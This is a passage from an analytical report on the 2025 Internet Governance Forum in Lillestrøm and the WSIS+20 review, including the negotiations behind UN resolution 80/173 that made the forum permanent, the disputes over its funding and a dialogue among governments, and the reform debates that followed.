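Close to 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff from more than 30 countries attended a separate track in Lillestrøm. The Norwegian parliament and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an international organisation of parliaments, helped run it. The legislators' output document, reproduced in the IGF's summary, opens with "We, parliamentarians" and calls on parliaments to set transparency standards for digital platforms and protect journalists. It also calls on the IPU, the IGF and UN bodies to publish regular reports on how parliaments are carrying out the IPU's 2024 resolution on AI.

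The youth track produced seven messages, drawn from two regional workshops and a summit in Lillestrøm. They focus on social media and age verification. The young participants wanted platforms to turn off addictive features such as infinite scroll and to give teenagers the highest privacy settings by default. They also warned that age limits could harm marginalised young people who depend on social media for support.

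The two groups differed on how to regulate platforms. The young participants said self-regulation had "proven insufficient", while the legislators wanted to keep self-regulatory and voluntary measures alongside public policy. Neither text is binding or lists its individual supporters, but readers can see which group holds which view. The Messages combine so many unnamed sources that such disagreements are hard to find.

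### The value of a text that binds nobody

At the WGIG reunion, Baher Esmat of ICANN defended the forum's lack of decision-making power. He said the founders had intended this, and that it lets everyone contribute on an equal footing. Another former WGIG member said the forum could alert governments to problems in their own countries that they had not noticed. The Messages are a quick way to do this, since an official with no time for hundreds of session reports can read 16 pages.

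An audience member asked why governments would bother to attend a forum that only frames issues for other bodies to decide. Jovan Kurbalija, head of the Diplo Foundation, replied that governments stay away because they do not find answers to their questions. He had complained earlier that contributions to consultations disappear, and suggested using AI to trace each one to the final document. Such tracing would help with the Messages' lack of attribution but would not make them binding.

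A joint position endorsed by 177 national, regional and youth forums asked for the IGF to produce non-binding recommendations and policy briefs, and for mechanisms to monitor what happens to its results. The Tunis Agenda already allows the IGF to make recommendations, but to issue them in its own name, it would need a way to settle disagreements among its participants. The secretariat does not have to settle these disagreements as long as it only compiles participants' views.

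## The dispute over the forum's future and the UN's decision

The General Assembly made the IGF permanent on 17 December 2025 in resolution 80/173, the outcome of the WSIS+20 review. According to *WSIS+20*, CircleID's account of the talks, nobody in the final negotiations challenged the forum's permanence. Governments argued about who would pay for the forum and whether part of it should be reserved for them.

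### What speakers in Lillestrøm wanted

Ministers and officials set out their positions at a session on the review on the last morning. Tung said a permanent mandate was a "key priority" for Norway because it would make the forum more predictable, and that the forum would also need more predictable funding. Maggie Jones, a British minister, said the forum's supporters had spent 20 years trying to prove themselves and would be heard more widely once they no longer had to. She cited research crediting the forum with helping internet exchange points, where networks swap traffic, to spread in Africa. Fabrizia Benini of the European Commission said the global conversation on digital policy had a home in the IGF and that "this home needs to be permanent", according to the captioning in the Internet Governance Forum's *Charting the Path Forward For the WSIS+20 Review* (2025).

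Kurtis Lindqvist, the head of ICANN, called the review a test of whether people still valued "global coordination over institutional control". He argued that the forum's participants share ideas more freely because they do not have to negotiate a declaration, and he feared that something more rigid or political would replace it. He still wanted the forum to produce more written output and to be properly funded. ICANN has a stake in the argument, since some governments have long wanted more say over its work.

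The 177 national, regional and youth forums went further than ICANN on output by requesting non-binding recommendations. Bertrand de La Chapelle of the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network wanted to change the forum's organisation as well, a subject that Maria Fernanda Garza of the Leadership Panel had raised. He doubted that governments could settle the forum's role and structure by December, and proposed that a group modelled on the WGIG do so in 2026.

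Agreement among participants was a poor guide to how the negotiations would go. Qusai Al Shatti of Kuwait called the forum's survival a "gray area" and asked for assurances. Raúl Echeberría of the Latin American Internet Association said that diplomats in New York were following the talks, but that most officials he spoke to in national capitals did not know about them.

### The call to end WSIS

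The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic group in the United States, wanted the General Assembly to end WSIS and let the IGF continue outside the UN, much as ICANN had become independent of the US government. It argued that the UN could not mediate between rival great powers, and cited the UN's response to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. After the review, it also argued that private investment had driven most of the growth in connectivity since 2005, while the Digital Solidarity Fund that came out of WSIS had failed in Africa. It said 90% or more of development came from outside government, but gave no source for the figure.

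The Project admitted that it was in the minority. An independent forum could probably have found money, because the IGF already relied on voluntary contributions. Attracting governments would have been harder, since those that want a larger role for the UN would have had little reason to attend a forum that had left the UN.

The Project also organised a debate at a symposium of GigaNet, a network of internet governance scholars. One panellist, Alexander Klimburg, defended WSIS, saying it "indirectly legitimizes ICANN and IANA". (IANA keeps the central registries of internet names and numbers.) Without WSIS, he said, there would be "no legal basis for ICANN". The Project replied that ICANN's legal basis is California's law on nonprofit corporations, over which the UN has no power. In the Project's view, ICANN gained its legitimacy in 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of the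 registries. Klimburg's remarks are quoted from his opponents' account, which may leave out qualifications he made.

The Project is right that ICANN's legal existence cannot depend on WSIS, because ICANN was founded in 1998, five years before the first WSIS summit. Klimburg's point about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. In the Tunis Agenda, governments accepted that companies and civil society had a role in governing the internet. ICANN would survive without that text, but its critics could more easily argue that states had never accepted its role. The 2016 handover addressed the complaint that one government had too much power, but the world's governments did not decide it. The Project itself later complained that resolution 80/173 does not formally recognise the handover, which suggests that it too sees some value in UN recognition.

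### How outsiders could reach the negotiators

Two UN ambassadors, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, led the review as co-facilitators. On 20 June, three days before the forum opened, they published an "elements paper" listing what the review's outcome might include, and they accepted written comments until 15 July. They spent the week in Lillestrøm attending workshops and meeting participants. They also held an open consultation, where several speakers asked for a permanent mandate and sustainable funding, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Open Consultation session with Co-Facilitators*.

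The co-facilitators also set up an informal sounding board of about ten volunteers from the MAG and the Leadership Panel, none of whom could represent a government. Janina said they would choose members for a balance of regions and genders, and everyone else could still write to them directly. Christine Arida of the Egyptian government wanted governments and other groups to discuss the drafts together. She also asked the organisers to stop holding consultations on Fridays, which are part of the weekend in Egypt.

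At the same session, Markus Kummer remembered chairing negotiations at the first WSIS summit in 2003, when member states asked him to send all non-government participants out of the room. "We have come a long way since," he said. In December 2025, governments again negotiated the final text alone. CircleID reports that the sounding board held office hours and published statements, but its members could not enter the negotiating room even as silent observers. Few governments had attended the consultations with other groups.

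In its comments on the drafts, the board supported a permanent IGF and asked for stable funding and formal recognition of national, regional and youth forums, according to CADE's *The informal multistakeholder sounding board calls for greater transparency human rights focus*. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's technical community, called a permanent IGF and other core commitments "non-negotiable" in its comments on the first full draft. Once the closed talks began, groups like these depended on friendly governments to argue for them.

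### From the zero draft to the final text

The co-facilitators published that first version, the "zero draft", at the end of August. CADE's *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available* (2025) reported that it already included a permanent mandate. The co-facilitators revised the draft four times before the president of the General Assembly produced the final text. The table compares the provisions on the forum in the drafts of 7 November (UN DESA, 2025), 3 December (UN DESA), 11 December (UN DESA) and 13 December (UN DESA), and in the resolution.

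| Version | Status | Dialogue for governments | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | Permanent forum | No provision | Secretary-General to make proposals on future funding |
| 3 December | Permanent, with a UN DESA secretariat and "appropriate staffing and resources" | No provision | Secretary-General to propose a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions |
| 11 December | Same | IGF to consider a segment for dialogue between governments and other groups | Same mix |
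| 13 December | Same | IGF to work on a segment for dialogue among governments, open to everyone | Proposal still due, but no mention of a mix |
| Final text | Same | IGF to work on a dialogue among governments in which everyone takes part | Same as 13 December |

The forum gained a firmer institutional footing on 3 December, but the draft of 13 December dropped the funding formula. That draft also raised the forum's status somewhat by changing the description of its role as a platform from "unique and global" to "primary", which matches the Global Digital Compact. In paragraph 99 of the resolution, states promise the forum a "stable and sustainable basis" in line with UN budget procedures. In paragraph 103, they invite the Secretary-General to propose, during the Assembly's 80th session, which ended in September 2026, how to fund it. States therefore agreed that the forum should have secure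 funding but did not agree where the money would come from.

These late changes came in a week when the review nearly failed. Governments began the final talks on 9 December, and by 11 December they had put most of the 127 paragraphs in brackets, which mark disputed wording. The co-facilitators then circulated a new draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. A few governments objected, 55 paragraphs came back into dispute, and the United States said it could not support the document. The draft of 13 December also met opposition. The Assembly's president settled the final version overnight and presented it on the morning of 16 December, when the high-level meeting opened.

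The United States had voted against a preparatory resolution in April and indicated it might call for a vote on the outcome. CircleID reports that leading US technology organisations then wrote to the State Department, asking it to keep supporting the IGF. The US delegate spoke last on 17 December and did not ask for a vote, but rejected the references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals. The letter may have helped avert a vote, though the timing alone does not prove it.

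Nobody blocked the text, so the Assembly adopted it by consensus, but the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, found it too weak on funding for closing digital divides and on the role of governments. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* also records reservations from Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria about the text's language on gender and human rights.

### A dialogue for governments

Accounts differ on what governments seeking a larger role asked for. According to the Internet Governance Project, some states, particularly in the G77 and China group, wanted a separate forum for governments only. CircleID describes a proposal for a governmental track inside the IGF, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations, and names Russia among those dissatisfied with the existing arrangements. The co-facilitators' December drafts contain only the track inside the IGF, so any formal proposal for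 a separate forum had been dropped by then.

Supporters of the governmental track thought governments needed more opportunity to discuss digital policy with each other, and some saw it as a way to deliver the "enhanced cooperation" promised in Tunis. Opponents feared that it would change the forum's multistakeholder character. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, which gives both sides' reasons, notes that the IGF already has separate tracks for groups such as parliamentarians. That weakens the objection to simply having a governmental track, but a track with power to negotiate would have been a much bigger change, because the forum has avoided negotiated texts since it began.

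In the compromise, paragraph 101, states ask the forum to develop "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The final text omits the word "segment" and includes no mandate to negotiate. It also does not define participation, so companies and civil society could have a full part in the discussion or a few minutes at the end. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation that followed the talks, expects that whether the dialogue amounts to more than the existing parliamentary track will depend on how it is implemented.

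Governments changed little on enhanced cooperation itself. In paragraph 91 they reaffirm that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". In paragraph 92 they recall a working group on the subject that met from 2016 to 2018 and, according to the Internet Governance Project, led to no substantive action. Both provisions were already in the draft of 7 November. Repeating the term was easier than defining it because people disagreed about what it requires. Iran wanted something stronger, while the Nigerian consultant Jimson Olufuye had said in Lillestrøm that enhanced cooperation was already working at the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where governments decide after hearing from others.

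### AI goes mostly to other bodies

The resolution gives the IGF no specific task on AI. In paragraphs 84 to 87, the UN General Assembly notes the Compact's approaches to AI governance, notes the work to establish the Scientific Panel and welcomes the Global Dialogue. Earlier drafts expressed stronger support, reaffirming the Compact's approach and welcoming the Panel, but the co-facilitators changed both verbs to "note" on 13 December.

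The paragraphs also cover training. In November the co-facilitators wanted the Secretary-General to set up an AI research programme and a fellowship for officials. Some governments feared duplication, according to CADE, and the final text gives the work to an existing group of UN agencies. That group is to map current training, fill gaps through a fellowship and research programmes, and report to the first Global Dialogue. PNAI had offered to be a hub for this kind of work, but states did not accept. The forum can still discuss AI, since paragraph 96 covers "emerging issues" and paragraph 102 mentions emerging technologies.

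### Whether the UN has absorbed the forum

The Internet Governance Project had wanted the forum to be independent and saw the result as the opposite. In its view, the resolution brings the forum inside the multilateral system and makes it an official function of the UN bureaucracy. It asked whether the IGF would spread multistakeholder practices through the UN or whether the UN would make internet governance more intergovernmental. However, it thought the dialogue among governments was "not a bad idea" if states brought their positions back to the other groups for discussion.

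UN officials already convened the forum and ran its secretariat, so it was closer to the UN than talk of absorption implies. The resolution removes the forum's expiry date and ties it to UN budget procedures. The budget change is the better reason for concern, since member states approve the UN's budget and core funding would give them a new way to put pressure on the forum. Voluntary funding has a similar weakness, because donors can stop paying.

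Supporters expect a permanent place in the UN to attract more governments to the forum, and large technology companies may follow to meet them. The forum will also no longer have to campaign for its survival every ten years. CircleID counts 51 references to the multistakeholder approach in the text, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda and 19 in the 2015 outcome, and takes this as evidence that the approach is growing stronger. Word counts are weak evidence, especially for a document that governments finished behind closed doors. A better test will be who takes part in the new dialogue and on what terms.

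### How much Lillestrøm influenced the result

States cite the "outcomes" of the Norway meeting in the preamble to resolution 80/173, along with several other sources, including a UN commission's report and the WSIS Forum. The European Union (2025) proposed a similar reference for the preamble. These references show that negotiators recognised the meeting as an official contribution, but not that it changed anyone's position.

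Permanence already had support before the Lillestrøm meeting. Benini said that EU governments had endorsed a common position on the review beforehand, and Norway and Britain presented permanence as their settled aim. The Internet Governance Project, which had good reason to look for opposition, wrote that everyone wanted the IGF to continue. The co-facilitators heard this in person for a week at Lillestrøm, which probably made it easier to include permanence in the zero draft.

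Some smaller requests also appear in the resolution. Jacqueline Pigatto of Data Privacy Brazil asked the co-facilitators to mention the NETmundial+10 guidelines, a set of recommendations from 2024 on running fair multistakeholder processes, and states "take note" of them in paragraph 94. Kummer wanted the text to recognise the forum's work between meetings, and paragraph 97 does. Neither idea was unique to Lillestrøm, so their inclusion can be credited only partly to the meeting. The provisions on the forum do not include De La Chapelle's proposal for a new working group.

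The meeting seems to have had little influence on the most disputed of those provisions, the segment for governments. The proposals Janina listed hearing about the IGF that week included an extended or permanent mandate, a new name and more attention to emerging technologies, but not a government segment. That first appeared in the draft of 11 December, after the closed talks had begun.

### The first months of permanence

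On 2 April 2026 a MAG working group held a webinar on what the forum should do next. David Souter, an expert on technology and development who gave the opening address, said, "Permanence is not a solution, it is an opportunity." In *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) combined the discussion with their own proposals.

Funding still divided the forum's supporters. Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society wanted the forum to no longer depend on voluntary contributions, while Craig Stanley-Adamson of the British government credited them with part of the forum's success and wanted companies to give more. Cassa and Esterhuysen argued that the secretariat would need more staff to serve a permanent forum, and that neither the MAG nor the Leadership Panel had a clear duty to check that agreed reforms were carried out. They left open whether the Panel should continue.

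Isabel Lois of the Swiss government thought the dialogue among governments could make the forum less daunting for states that rarely attend, as long as it did not become an intergovernmental track. Stanley-Adamson also warned against separating governments from everyone else. Cassa and Esterhuysen thought the G77's request deserved "a substantive response, not just an additional slot" in the programme. Chafic Chaya of Lebanon's national IGF said governments would need training, financial support and trust built up over time.

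Several proposals concerned the forum's output. Souter asked how much influence the IGF had on the World Bank or the boards of large technology companies, and said its documents had to be well researched and offer something distinctive. Anita Gurumurthy of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wanted clearer connections between discussions and the policies they could inform. Cassa and Esterhuysen described the current process for producing the Messages as an "overnight selection of extracts" from organisers' submissions. They called it inadequate for influencing other international bodies, though useful for telling the public what people had discussed.

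For the 2026 meeting, they proposed voluntary "laboratories" in which national and regional forums would compare experiences, and short policy briefs on one or two subjects. The briefs could set out disagreements and would not have to claim consensus. Jordan Carter of .AU suggested testing a session on a single question, such as age limits for social media. Organisers would recruit people from outside the usual community and decide in advance which policy process would receive the results. William Lee of the Australian government wanted quick progress because the UN will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027.
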